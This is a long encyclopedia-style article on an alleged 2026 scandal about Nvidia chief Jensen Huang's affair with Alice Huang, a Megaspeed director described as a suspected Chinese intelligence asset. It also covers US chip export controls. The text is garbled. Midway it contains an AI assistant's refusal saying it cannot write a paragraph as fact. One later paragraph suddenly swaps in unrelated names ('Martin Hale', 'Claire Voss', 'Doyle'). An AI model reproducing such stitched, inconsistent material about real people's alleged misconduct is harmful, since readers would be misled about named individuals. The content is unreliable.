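# The Nvidia scandal of 2026: Jensen Huang's relationship with an alleged Chinese spy

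## Nvidia, AI chip controls and the course of events

The Nvidia scandal of 2026 concerns the relationship between Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, and Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that was one of Nvidia's large Asian customers. Megaspeed was already under US investigation on suspicion of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times, citing US intelligence sources, reported that the two had a "close relationship" and that Alice Huang was a suspected Chinese spy. Jensen Huang then admitted an extramarital affair, resigned on 12 November and was back as chief executive on 23 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). Beijing calls the spying allegation a "smear", and Jensen Huang denies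 passing on sensitive information. As of 1 December there were no public charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

Jensen Huang's relationship with a customer's employee would ordinarily have been a matter for Nvidia's board, but it reached the US Senate because Nvidia sells AI chips that are subject to export controls. "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with," Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, told the hearing on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wanted to know whether Nvidia had made its money at the expense of national security, and why the government had let it.

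### AI chips and Nvidia's place in the market

An AI chip is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models use. The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To produce a word, the computer multiplies the input by the first layer of weights, adds up the products, and repeats this with the result for each later layer. In training, the computer does the same arithmetic, compares the output with the right answer, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch of examples. Each calculation is simple, but there are an enormous number of them, and most do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than a conventional processor that does a few at a time very quickly.

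Nvidia became known for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do this kind of parallel work to draw the images in video games. Around 2012 AI researchers showed that the same hardware was very good at training neural networks. Developers of the largest models now link tens of thousands of GPUs or more into what is effectively one machine. In a country short of such chips, even excellent researchers will train smaller models or wait longer for them, and they will be able to serve fewer users.

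Nvidia designs its chips and has other firms make them, mainly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. AMD sells competing chips and Google designs its own. But nearly two decades of software runs on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete racks, so a customer who switches has to replace much more than the chips. Thompson (2026), in *‘This Is an Insane Scandal’*, puts Nvidia's share of global AI chip sales at roughly 80 percent. That figure comes from a September 2025 presentation by the market research firm IDC, and because the market is growing so fast, it is only a rough guide to Nvidia's share today.

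Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about double the $57.0 billion of a year before. Data centre products, meaning AI chips and the systems around them, brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of the total. Net profit was $65.3 billion. Just over half of the data centre revenue, $60.1 billion, came from a handful of giant cloud companies, according to a summary of the regulatory filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, and sales to that group had nearly tripled in a year. Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, is a smaller cloud company. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data centre computing hardware in China.

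In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company with a stock market value of $5 trillion. Thompson wrote that its value fell by more than $1 trillion between the first news reports of the affair and 12 November 2026, the day Huang resigned.

### How the export controls work

Since 2022 the United States has blocked Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. The official reason is military, since chips that train a chatbot can also help design weapons or run surveillance. Thompson describes the purpose more broadly, as keeping China in second place in AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which also cover products ranging from machine tools to software.

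A chip's performance determines whether it falls under the controls. The Commerce Department scores each chip by its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the department's October 2023 revision of the rules, a chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. A second test measures performance per unit of chip area, to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine to the same effect. Washington has since changed the limits for particular Nvidia models more than once.

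The controls also cover servers that contain controlled chips. The chips usually travel this way, which explains why Huang referred to computers when he told the Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Whether a controlled chip needs an export licence depends on its destination. A licence is the Commerce Department's written permission for a transaction, and the company shipping the goods must apply for it. The 2023 rules require one for shipments to China, to any other country under a US arms embargo, and to a number of further countries, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. Singapore and Malaysia are not on the list, so a seller could ship a chip to a Singapore company without the licence it would need to ship the same chip to a company in Shanghai. The US government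 was concerned about who ended up with the computing power, and it did not object to Singapore, a friendly state and a hub for data centres, having some.

Since October 2023, however, a buyer outside China also counts as Chinese for this purpose if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. A Chinese firm cannot get round the rule by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary. A buyer's ultimate ownership can therefore determine whether a sale is lawful, even if the chips never leave Singapore.

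The controls still apply after a chip is delivered. A Singapore company that sends it on to China needs a US licence for that shipment, just as Nvidia would have needed one for the first. The United States claims jurisdiction under the regulations even over a chip made in a Taiwanese factory, because the factory uses American technology.

This leaves open how anyone can tell, at the time of sale, where a chip will be a year later. If a sale needs no licence, no official reviews it in advance, and the seller has to vet the buyer. The seller must check the buyer's name against the government's lists of restricted parties and find out who owns the buyer, what the chips are for and where they will be. It may not go ahead if it knows that a violation will follow. Under the regulations, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and a seller cannot protect itself by deliberately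 not asking.

The Commerce Department also publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller must resolve before it ships. Its May 2025 guidance on advanced chips lists, among others, a customer with no history of buying such chips before October 2022 and a data centre without the power or cooling to run what it has ordered. A buyer that passes honest checks and then smuggles the chips is mainly to blame, but the seller may also be liable if it shipped despite warning signs. According to ChinaTechNews, the Financial Times has reported that Megaspeed satisfied Nvidia in 2023 that it was a proper customer. Much of the dispute is about how thoroughly Nvidia checked.

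Officials can still check afterwards by asking the seller for its records and, with the host country's help, visiting the data centre to look for the machines. They used both methods in the Megaspeed inquiry, about which the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement on 17 November 2026. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site. The Justice Department is involved because breaches can also be crimes. *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026) reports that the department has served Nvidia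 with subpoenas, and cites a source who said Nvidia itself was not the target.

The Commerce Department can also use the Entity List, a register of companies and people to whom nobody may send US-controlled goods without a licence. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), the listing requires a licence for every item subject to the regulations, and applications face a "presumption of denial". The department can list a company without proving that it broke the law. Here it cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced hardware, but made no finding that a diversion had taken place.

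The 2023 rules covered the movement of hardware, which left a gap: they generally did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Singapore or Malaysia and using them over the internet. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, mentioned smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" in a single sentence. Grouping them may well make sense politically, since each gives Chinese users access to American computing power, but smuggling a controlled chip into China is an offence, while renting it out from Singapore may be lawful.

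According to Thompson, Nvidia's Singapore sales grew tenfold over roughly the period of the affair. But Nvidia has pointed out that such figures are based on where it bills its customers, which may not be where the chips go.

### The two Huangs and Megaspeed

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since, apart from eleven days in November 2026. Thompson says he has about 60 direct reports, many times the usual number, and notes that he has said he does not believe in succession planning. Huang is also close to the Trump administration. He has travelled abroad with President Donald Trump and lobbied on chip sales to China.

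Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, is not related to Jensen Huang. Thompson writes that she worked for years as a television journalist, moved into finance and became a director of Megaspeed in 2023. As of 25 November 2026, she had not commented publicly since news of the affair broke, and her whereabouts were unknown.

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of a Chinese gaming company and took its current name in 2023. It rents out access to Nvidia GPUs, as ChinaTechNews' *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) explains, and within about two years it had bought billions of dollars' worth of them. The company says that its business is legitimate and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has also announced an internal investigation under outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

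### Chronology, October 2025 to December 2026

- 9 October 2025: The New York Times reports on Megaspeed's purchases and on Alice Huang's acquaintance with Huang, in an article that Heer (2026), in *A Scandal at the Centre of the Economy*, quotes.
- 29 October 2026: The New York Times reports the "close relationship" and the suspicion of spying.
- 4 November 2026: The chairs of three House committees ask Huang to a closed briefing, Public Trust Tracker records.
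- 8 November 2026: Huang admits to having been unfaithful to his wife, and Nvidia's board announces an independent investigation.
- 9 November 2026: Trump says that the FBI is "looking into" the matter.
- 12 November 2026: Huang resigns.
- 15 November 2026: PBS News reports Megaspeed's statement that Alice Huang left the company in 2025.
- 17 November 2026: The Commerce and Justice departments issue their joint statement on Megaspeed.
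- 23 November 2026: Huang returns as chief executive, and the Commerce Department files the rule that puts Megaspeed on the Entity List.
- 1 December 2026: House lawmakers question Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours.
- 2 December 2026: McGreevy and colleagues report the Justice Department's subpoenas to Nvidia.
- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee.
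- 6 December 2026: CBS News reports a Justice Department inquiry into Alice Huang for possible foreign-agent crimes, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026).

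## The relationship and the changing accounts of it

Almost everything on the public record about the affair itself comes from Jensen Huang, who answered questions about it twice in the first week of December 2026. On 1 December he was interviewed under oath and behind closed doors before the chairmen of two House committees, and on 3 December he appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Alice Huang has given no account. The dates therefore rest on his memory, which was uncertain. In the House interview he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He also said that he routinely deletes his messages, which would have been the obvious way to check his account.

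I don't know of any evidence that Jensen Huang had a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, or that he gave Congress differing accounts of one, so I can't write this paragraph as fact. The events may postdate my information. If you share the transcripts or reliable reporting, I can write the paragraph from those. If this is fiction, I can write it about an invented executive and company.

### What Huang has admitted

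The two met in 2023 at an event in Singapore, according to Outlook India's *‘I Made The First Move’*, which draws on the House transcript. On 2 June 2024, a Reuters photographer took a picture of them embracing after Huang's keynote at Computex, a computer trade fair in Taipei.

Jensen Huang told the senators that the affair started in the second half of 2024 and ended in early 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he was not ‘in love’ with Alice Huang* (2026). In the House interview, he said they had three or four sexual encounters. Asked there how the relationship had moved beyond business, he answered, "I made the first move." His answer bears on the suspicion that Chinese intelligence had steered Alice Huang towards him, but it does little to dispel it, since someone who sets out to attract a man can wait for him to act.

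They also continued to meet in public. Television cameras filmed them leaving a Taipei restaurant together on 22 May 2025, the last clearly documented public sighting of her that Gooding (2026) could establish in *Where is Alice Huang?*. When the Singapore authorities detained her in the late summer of 2025, she telephoned Huang for help. He has acknowledged the call and discussing her detention with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter.

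### Whether the dates fit together

Jensen Huang told the Senate that he last saw Alice Huang after she had resigned from Megaspeed, and that the affair was over by then. Megaspeed says she officially left on 30 August 2025, according to AsiaOne's *S’pore firm Megaspeed, tied to Jensen Huang’s alleged lover Alice Huang* (2026). At first sight, this conflicts with any account of the affair lasting into 2026, because if he last saw her in, say, September 2025, it had ended by then.

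The accounts clash only if the last meeting came soon after the resignation, and it apparently did not. Teter gave a sworn interview to the same House chairmen on 2 December. A summary of it, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), places a meeting between the two Huangs in China in May 2026, at which she asked him for a job at Nvidia. Jensen Huang similarly told the senators that when they last met she was interested in working for Nvidia, and that around that time she spoke to a group of its executives about her plans. If this was the May meeting, he last saw her almost nine months after she left Megaspeed in August 2025, and after the affair had ended in early 2026.

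Her known movements fit this. Gooding reports that the Singapore authorities returned her passport after an investigation, that she left the country on 26 February 2026, and that they barred her from returning. After that, China was a likely place for them to meet.

A smaller discrepancy remains, and the May meeting does not remove it. In the House interview Huang said, according to Outlook India, that the last sexual encounter took place in 2025. Two days later Senator Christopher Van Hollen asked him when his "sexual relationship" with her had begun and when it had ended. Huang said "Late '24" for the beginning. For the end he offered "late 2024 to early 2026, something like that", as quoted in *In testimony, Jensen Huang reveals when sexual affair with Alice began* (2026). One could save both answers by supposing that the couple stopped sleeping together in 2025 and parted a few months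 later. But Van Hollen had asked about the sexual relationship specifically, and "something like that" sounds like a man giving a rough span. The safest statement is that the affair ended somewhere between an unspecified month of 2025 and early 2026.

If Singapore held Alice Huang's passport from her detention until February 2026, any meeting between her and Jensen Huang in those months must have taken place in Singapore. Investigators could probably check his travel records to see whether he was there.

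The end date matters because it determines whether Huang was still having the affair while Nvidia was dealing with Megaspeed. After Huang told Teter, Nvidia's chief lawyer, about the detention, Teter called the Commerce Department to ask about the woman. The affair was still going on at that point according to the dates Huang gave the Senate. The dates he gave the House leave this unclear, because the answer depends on the month of the last encounter.

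The timing of the affair also matters to the question of a job. CNA's *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief explored job for Alice Huang* (2026) reports that, according to a US lawmaker who had heard Teter's testimony, Huang had considered hiring Alice Huang for a government relations post in China. The article describes her as the woman he "was having an affair with". Huang told the senators that she "had some good ideas" about Nvidia's position in China, and that he "simply made it available to the rest of the team". Only Huang has vouched for his claim that the affair was over by then, and Teter cannot confirm it because he did not know about the affair. Even if Huang is right about the timing, the executives who listened to her ideas did not know that she had recently been his lover, which most people would want to know before assessing a job candidate sent by their chief executive.

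### The crisis firm

The first sign that Huang expected trouble dates from October 2025, the month of the New York Times article on Megaspeed. Wired, citing two unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that a crisis communications firm, Heller, had handled Huang's "behind-the-scenes communications" since at least October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the report in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had an Affair With a Chinese Spy*, a post whose title treats the spying allegation as settled. Wired also said that the firm's founder, Risa Heller, has a reputation for helping powerful men who face allegations of sexual misconduct and other personal controversies.

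Huang may have hired the firm before the article appeared, since Wired dates its work only to "since at least October 2025". Even if he hired it because of the article, he may not have been worried about the affair. Heller also does ordinary corporate communications, and an article linking Nvidia's chief executive to a customer suspected of smuggling would be reason enough to want help with the press. What Huang told the firm about Alice Huang is not publicly known. If he told it about the affair, he was preparing for disclosure a year before he admitted anything, while his own general counsel knew nothing. Otherwise, the hiring is weak evidence about the affair either way.

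In May 2026 Culper, an investment firm that had bet on Nvidia's shares falling, published a report saying that Huang "seems to have a close relationship" with Alice Huang. Culper based this partly on public outings, including the Taipei dinner, and on a former Nvidia employee who said that colleagues had speculated about how special the relationship was. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report, counts it among the hints that people should have picked up at the time.

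### "Not unusual or unexpected"

The New York Times published its story on 29 October 2026, and *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026) summarised it the same day. John Rizzo, Nvidia's head of policy communications, responded for the company, saying, "Jensen's interactions with Miss Huang are not unusual or unexpected." Senator Jack Reed read that sentence back to Huang five weeks later.

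Rizzo seems not to have known about the relationship. Huang told the hearing that he had not disclosed it to Rizzo, according to the Reuters report in The Star, *Nvidia CEO said he did not disclose sexual relationship with Alice Huang* (2026). Rizzo did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on 3 December, so this too is Huang's account, but there is little reason to doubt it because it counts against him.

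Whether the sentence was false depends on the word "interactions". If Rizzo meant only the business meetings and dinners that the head of Nvidia regularly has with important customers, the sentence was true but badly misleading. Few readers would have taken it so narrowly. The newspaper was reporting a "close relationship", so by calling the dealings "not unusual", the company told the public that nothing out of the ordinary was going on, which was false. Reuters went a little further and wrote that Nvidia had "denied" the sexual relationship. The sentence that Reed quoted contains no such denial, which may be why the company could later avoid retracting one.

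Reed asked Huang why he had not corrected the statement. "I did not share that I had sex with Alice," Huang replied. This explains how Rizzo came to say something untrue. It does not explain why the statement stood for the next ten days, until Huang admitted his infidelity on 8 November. On his own testimony nobody else at Nvidia knew about the relationship, so he was the only person there who could have known that the statement needed correcting.

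Huang's answer to Reed leaves open whether he saw the wording before Rizzo sent it. If he read it and let it go out, he misled the public through a spokesman who did not know the truth, which is much worse than failing to correct Rizzo's honest mistake afterward.

### What Huang told his own executives

On Friday 6 November the Financial Times reported that Jensen Huang and Alice Huang had had a romantic relationship. He has since confirmed that part of the report.

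Teter told the House chairmen that he had learned of the relationship shortly before the Financial Times published its story. He described the news as "Not good", according to Shalev (2026), in *THE TETER TRANSCRIPTS*. The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips* gives a slightly different sequence, in which the relationship became public on the Friday and Teter then went to Huang's home to ask whether a news report about it was true. The two accounts need not conflict. Newspapers normally put a story like this to the company before they print it, so Teter could have heard what was coming and still have wanted to hear it from Huang once the story was out. On either account, Teter, Nvidia's chief lawyer, learned of the relationship more than a week after the company had publicly described these dealings as normal.

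On 14 November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Huang had misled several Nvidia leaders about the nature of the relationship, including Teter and the chief marketing officer, Alison Wagonfeld. Slashdot's *Ex-Nvidia CEO Misled Company Leaders On Affair With Chinese Businesswoman* (2026) quotes the report. "Misled" could mean that Huang directly denied an affair to Teter, or that he let colleagues continue to believe something he knew was false.

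Sworn testimony now supports at least the second. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Huang told the House chairmen, "And nobody knew about my personal relationship with Alice." He had plenty of chances to tell Teter. Teter testified that he first heard of Alice Huang in the spring or summer of 2025, when Raymond Teh, a senior Nvidia executive, told him about a meeting on Singapore's investigation of her. Huang had attended that meeting, along with a Megaspeed lawyer and Jay Puri, another senior Nvidia executive. Huang and Teter later discussed the detention before Teter called the Commerce Department. In 2026, according to Outlook India, Teter advised Huang to cut off contact with Alice Huang because of the scrutiny of Megaspeed. Teter must therefore have known that the two were in touch, and Huang had every reason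 to tell him what kind of contact it was, but Teter did not learn this until November.

It would be useful to know when in 2026 Teter gave the advice. If it was before May, Jensen Huang met Alice Huang in China after his general counsel had told him to stay away from her. If it was afterwards, the advice may be why that meeting was their last.

Mowshowitz headed one part of his post, written on 10 November, "Jensen Huang Lied About the Affair". The evidence for concealment is now about as strong as it could be, since Huang has sworn to it. The evidence for an outright lie to a colleague is weaker. It consists of what unnamed people told Reuters, and neither Huang nor Teter has publicly described a conversation in which Huang denied the affair.

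In the House interview, Huang used the secrecy of the relationship as a defence. The chairmen asked when he had learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact," he said, and he argued that because nobody knew about the relationship, it could not have affected whether his staff informed him. That argument holds if his staff did not know, but it does not address what Huang himself did or asked for.

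Teter also contradicted Jensen Huang, testifying that he had told him about the block "right away" and that "he accepted it". Teter dated the block to October 2025, four months later than the Commerce and Justice departments had said. If he is right, Alice Huang had already left Megaspeed when Nvidia cut it off, but by the dates Jensen Huang gave the Senate, the two were still lovers.

### The November memo and the December testimony

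Huang's message to Nvidia's staff on 8 November, two days after the Financial Times report, was his first admission. He said that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he apologised to his colleagues. "You deserve better from me," he told them, as quoted in ABC News' *Alleged espionage scandal and affair rocks Jensen Huang's world* (2026). Unlike Rizzo, Huang knew all the facts when he wrote. What he admitted was true, but it was incomplete. It took another three and a half weeks, and questions from Congress, before he said when the affair had begun and ended. The other affair that he acknowledged at the Senate hearing, with a senior Nvidia executive, makes the message look more incomplete still.

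Hale prepared his opening statement for the Senate with similar care. In *Statement of Martin Hale*, Hale (2026) wrote that he had never given Claire Voss confidential information and that "during my interactions with Claire Voss" he had not believed she was a spy. He then wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and a few lines later he referred to "my affairs", in the plural, but he never wrote that he had had an affair with Voss. The omission can hardly have deceived anybody, since everyone in the room already knew about the affair. Still, he used "interactions", the same word as in Doyle's October statement, and spoke publicly of a sexual relationship with Voss only under questioning.

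The Senate testimony of 3 December was the fullest account that Huang had given in public. Set beside the House transcript, it differs on more than the end of the affair.

Huang's accounts differ on whether he left his phone and laptop unattended. In the House interview he said that he had done so while meeting Alice Huang in 2024, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang gives new details of Alice Huang affair* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary likewise says that she could have had access to his devices while he was in China. Two days later, according to The Straits Times, he told the senators that he had not left his phone and laptop with her unsupervised, though he added that he needed to be more careful and now had new devices. Perhaps he was distinguishing between leaving a laptop in a room and handing it to someone to look after. Without some such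 distinction, the two answers contradict each other. The House answer is more damaging, and it is the one he gave under oath.

Huang's accounts also differ on his US security clearance, the official permission to see classified information. According to The Business Times, his high-level clearance required him to report contacts with foreigners, especially intimate ones. At the Senate hearing, he said that he could not remember whether his clearance had been active at the time, and that lawyers had advised him he did not have to disclose Alice Huang on the government form. In the House transcript, however, he confirmed that he had had an "active security clearance" during what the questioner called a "close and continuing relationship" with her.

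Huang may have been inconsistent within the House interview itself, or the accounts of it may simply differ. The committee's summary says that he did not recall whether he held a clearance or whether he had reported the relationship. The Business Times says that he acknowledged the clearance and never reported her. The questioning lasted more than 11 hours, so he could have failed to recall the clearance at first and acknowledged it later. On the reporting, though, "never reported" is a stronger claim than "does not recall reporting". Surprisingly, the weaker claim comes from Republican chairmen who accused Huang of "willful blindness" in the same press release.

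The legal advice he cited leaves a gap of its own. A lawyer can only advise on the facts that the client supplies, and Huang has testified that nobody knew about the relationship while it lasted. Either he told the lawyers about the affair, in which case "nobody knew" was an exaggeration or the advice came later, or he asked them about a business acquaintance and received an answer that did not cover a lover. He did not tell the senators which lawyers he meant, or when he had asked them.

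## What US intelligence reportedly concluded about Alice Huang

Public accounts of Alice Huang's alleged ties to Chinese intelligence come from unnamed people describing classified surveillance. As of early December 2026, no US agency had published the evidence, and although Jensen Huang had admitted the affair, nobody had admitted any espionage.

The allegation became public on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that US officials "had concluded" that Alice Huang was an asset of Chinese intelligence and was passing information to Beijing. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026) quotes the passage. The strength of the allegation depends on what the officials meant by "asset" and how sure they were. Later coverage added the terms "spy", "recruited" and "honeypot", each of which needs different evidence.

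### Officers, agents, assets and contacts

An intelligence officer is an employee of an intelligence service. Tatlow's *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang* describes the case of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. He pretended to work for Chinese universities and paid for engineers from GE Aviation and other companies to lecture in China. While the engineers were at dinner, his colleagues copied the contents of the computers left in their hotel rooms. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. To show that Alice Huang was an officer, US agencies would need evidence of employment, such as a rank, a salary or a superior.

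A recruited agent has agreed to work for the service and takes instructions from it, but is not on its staff. Ji Chaoqun, one of Xu's recruits, was a student in Chicago who bought background reports on eight Americans, several of whom worked for defence contractors, and sent them to China in a file labelled as exam questions. A jury convicted him in 2022. The key evidence in such a case is an assignment and some sign that the person accepted it.

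"Asset" is a looser word, which American officials generally use for anyone who supplies information or help to an intelligence service without being one of its officers. That includes Ji, but also a person who trades gossip for favours, and even someone who does not realise who is asking. Tatlow also applies it to officers working under business cover. The Times's sentence therefore means that information reached Beijing, but does not specify whether Alice Huang took orders.

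A Chinese executive in a strategic industry can also hardly avoid ordinary contact with officials. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. If an official asks a businesswoman what she heard at a trade fair, and she repeats what a supplier told her over dinner about next year's chips, she has passed information to the state. A foreign agency that overheard the conversation might well call her an asset, even though she went to the dinner because she wanted chips and nobody sent her to seduce the supplier.

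In a honeypot operation, an intelligence service uses a romantic or sexual relationship to gain access to a target or leverage over him. In the mid-1980s Clayton Lonetree, a US Marine who guarded the embassy in Moscow, began an affair with a Soviet woman who worked there. She introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", a KGB officer who soon wanted documents. That introduction tied the romance to the KGB. Lonetree confessed, and a court-martial convicted him of espionage in 1987. No comparable link has come to light in Alice Huang's case, such as an instruction to get close to Jensen Huang, a report from her to an officer about the relationship, or an attempt to blackmail him.

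A person can also have an affair and be in contact with the Ministry of State Security without either being the reason for the other. Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, was an FBI informant on China who had an affair with her FBI handler for most of two decades. She was also in touch with the ministry, at first with the FBI's approval. Prosecutors accused her of copying classified papers that the handler brought to her house. A judge dismissed the case in 2005 because of the prosecutors' conduct, and she later pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI and to a tax offence. The FBI had introduced her to the handler, so Beijing had not needed to arrange the affair.

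### What the newspapers reported

According to the New York Times's account of 29 October, US officials first looked at Alice Huang because her company might have been steering chips to China. The Times reported that they concluded she was an asset, and that surveillance of her then revealed she was close to Nvidia's chief executive. If that order is right, the officials did not base their conclusion on the relationship.

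The surveillance had gone on for at least a year, according to the Times report of 6 November, quoted at length in Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026). Surveillance alone is poor evidence that its target is a spy. US law lets the agencies listen to a foreigner abroad if they expect to gain useful intelligence, and an executive suspected of diverting chips would qualify even without any contact with spies.

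On 6 November the Financial Times and the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang. The New York Times cited "people briefed on U.S. surveillance", who said her task was to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. They said this was part of an effort to learn about American AI chips and perhaps to get Nvidia to push for selling its best ones to China. These claims are much more specific than the description of her as an "asset". Neither report established when she was recruited. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy*, which relays the Financial Times, says it is unclear whether the ministry recruited her before she joined Megaspeed or after she had got to know Jensen Huang.

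On 22 November, The New York Times published the first dates for Alice Huang's contact with a Ministry of State Security officer, which it said lasted from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. The article, reprinted by The Straits Times as *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), cited people who knew of intelligence reports describing the encounters. The agencies also had evidence that her business partner Kang Wei, often introduced as her husband, worked with the ministry. US officials were still trying to establish the extent and duration of the pair's work for Chinese intelligence.

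The November report is the most specific of the three, but its central claim is the most modest. Being "in touch with" an officer for a year and a half is suspicious, but the phrase could describe either a paid agent who delivered reports or a nervous businesswoman who answered the officer's calls.

CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO* reports that US officials told congressional staff the ministry may have been watching her, and that it sought information from her after the affair had begun. In this account, she looks more like someone the ministry had noticed than someone it had sent. The summary of the briefing does not say whether she provided the information.

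### Confirmation and repetition

Dozens of headlines call Alice Huang a spy, but few of those outlets had their own sources. Reuters's 23 November report that she had been in contact with the ministry relayed the previous day's New York Times article. Deccan Chronicle's *Alice Huang in Touch With Chinese Spy Agency During Affair* (2026) acknowledges this with the word "Report" in its headline. Political Wire, Slashdot and Tom's Hardware also relay other newspapers' reporting. They show what the Times or the Financial Times printed but provide no additional evidence for it.

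The claim also changed as other outlets repeated it. The New York Times wrote that the ministry had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang. The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by Beijing-recruited spy* added that she was recruited "to build a relationship with" him, which would make the relationship part of her assignment. Tom's Hardware put "honeypot operation" in its headline, although its article left open whether the ministry recruited her after the two already knew each other.

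That leaves the New York Times, the Financial Times and CBS News with reporting of their own. All three agree on a connection to the ministry, which carries some weight because each had to find people willing to talk and decide whether to believe them. But those people may all have been describing the same few intelligence reports. If an analyst misread an intercepted call, different officials who read the analyst's report could repeat the mistake in good faith to each newsroom. The agreement is therefore good evidence that US intelligence holds this view of Alice Huang, but weaker evidence that the view is right.

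In early November, Sam reported on an intelligence memo about Jensen and Alice Huang in *US Intelligence Memo Claims Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Had Romantic Relationship*, and said that no public evidence had established the alleged operation. Later reports added detail but no document, recording or named witness.

### How sure "concluded" is

US intelligence agencies have rules for saying how sure they are, set out in a directive that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Under the directive, "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent.

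Analysts give their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. It depends on how many sources they have, how reliable those sources are and how much they have had to assume. A weather forecaster with a century of records and a visitor who has spent one dry week in a town might both say that rain there is unlikely on a given day in June, but the forecaster could say so with high confidence and the visitor only with low confidence. Agencies can also differ in their confidence about the same judgement. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the US election, while the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had moderate confidence.

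None of the reports about Alice Huang gives a likelihood or a level of confidence, or says whether the agencies agreed. "Concluded" is a journalist's word and could describe almost any combination of these. It also combines at least three judgements: that she was in contact with the ministry, that she took instructions from it, and that it directed her relationship with Jensen Huang. Each depends on the one before, so the uncertainty compounds. In a hypothetical example, analysts might put the chance of contact at 96 percent, the chance that she took instructions if there was contact at 70 percent, and the chance that the ministry directed the relationship if she took instructions at 40 percent. It would then be almost certain that she was in contact, likely (0.96 × 0.7, or 67 percent) that she took instructions, and unlikely (27 percent) that the relationship was a honeypot operation. An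 official with these views could tell a reporter that the agencies had concluded she was an asset, and many readers would take that to mean the relationship was a honeypot operation.

### When leaked intelligence has misled

The allegation against Alice Huang may well have the same weakness as a 2020 claim about Russian bounties, in which the contacts were well established but their purpose was not. In June 2020, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had "concluded" that a Russian military intelligence unit had offered Taliban-linked fighters bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan. In April 2021, the Biden administration disclosed that the agencies had only low to moderate confidence in that judgement. They had high confidence in the narrower judgement that officers of the Russian unit had dealings with Afghan criminal networks.

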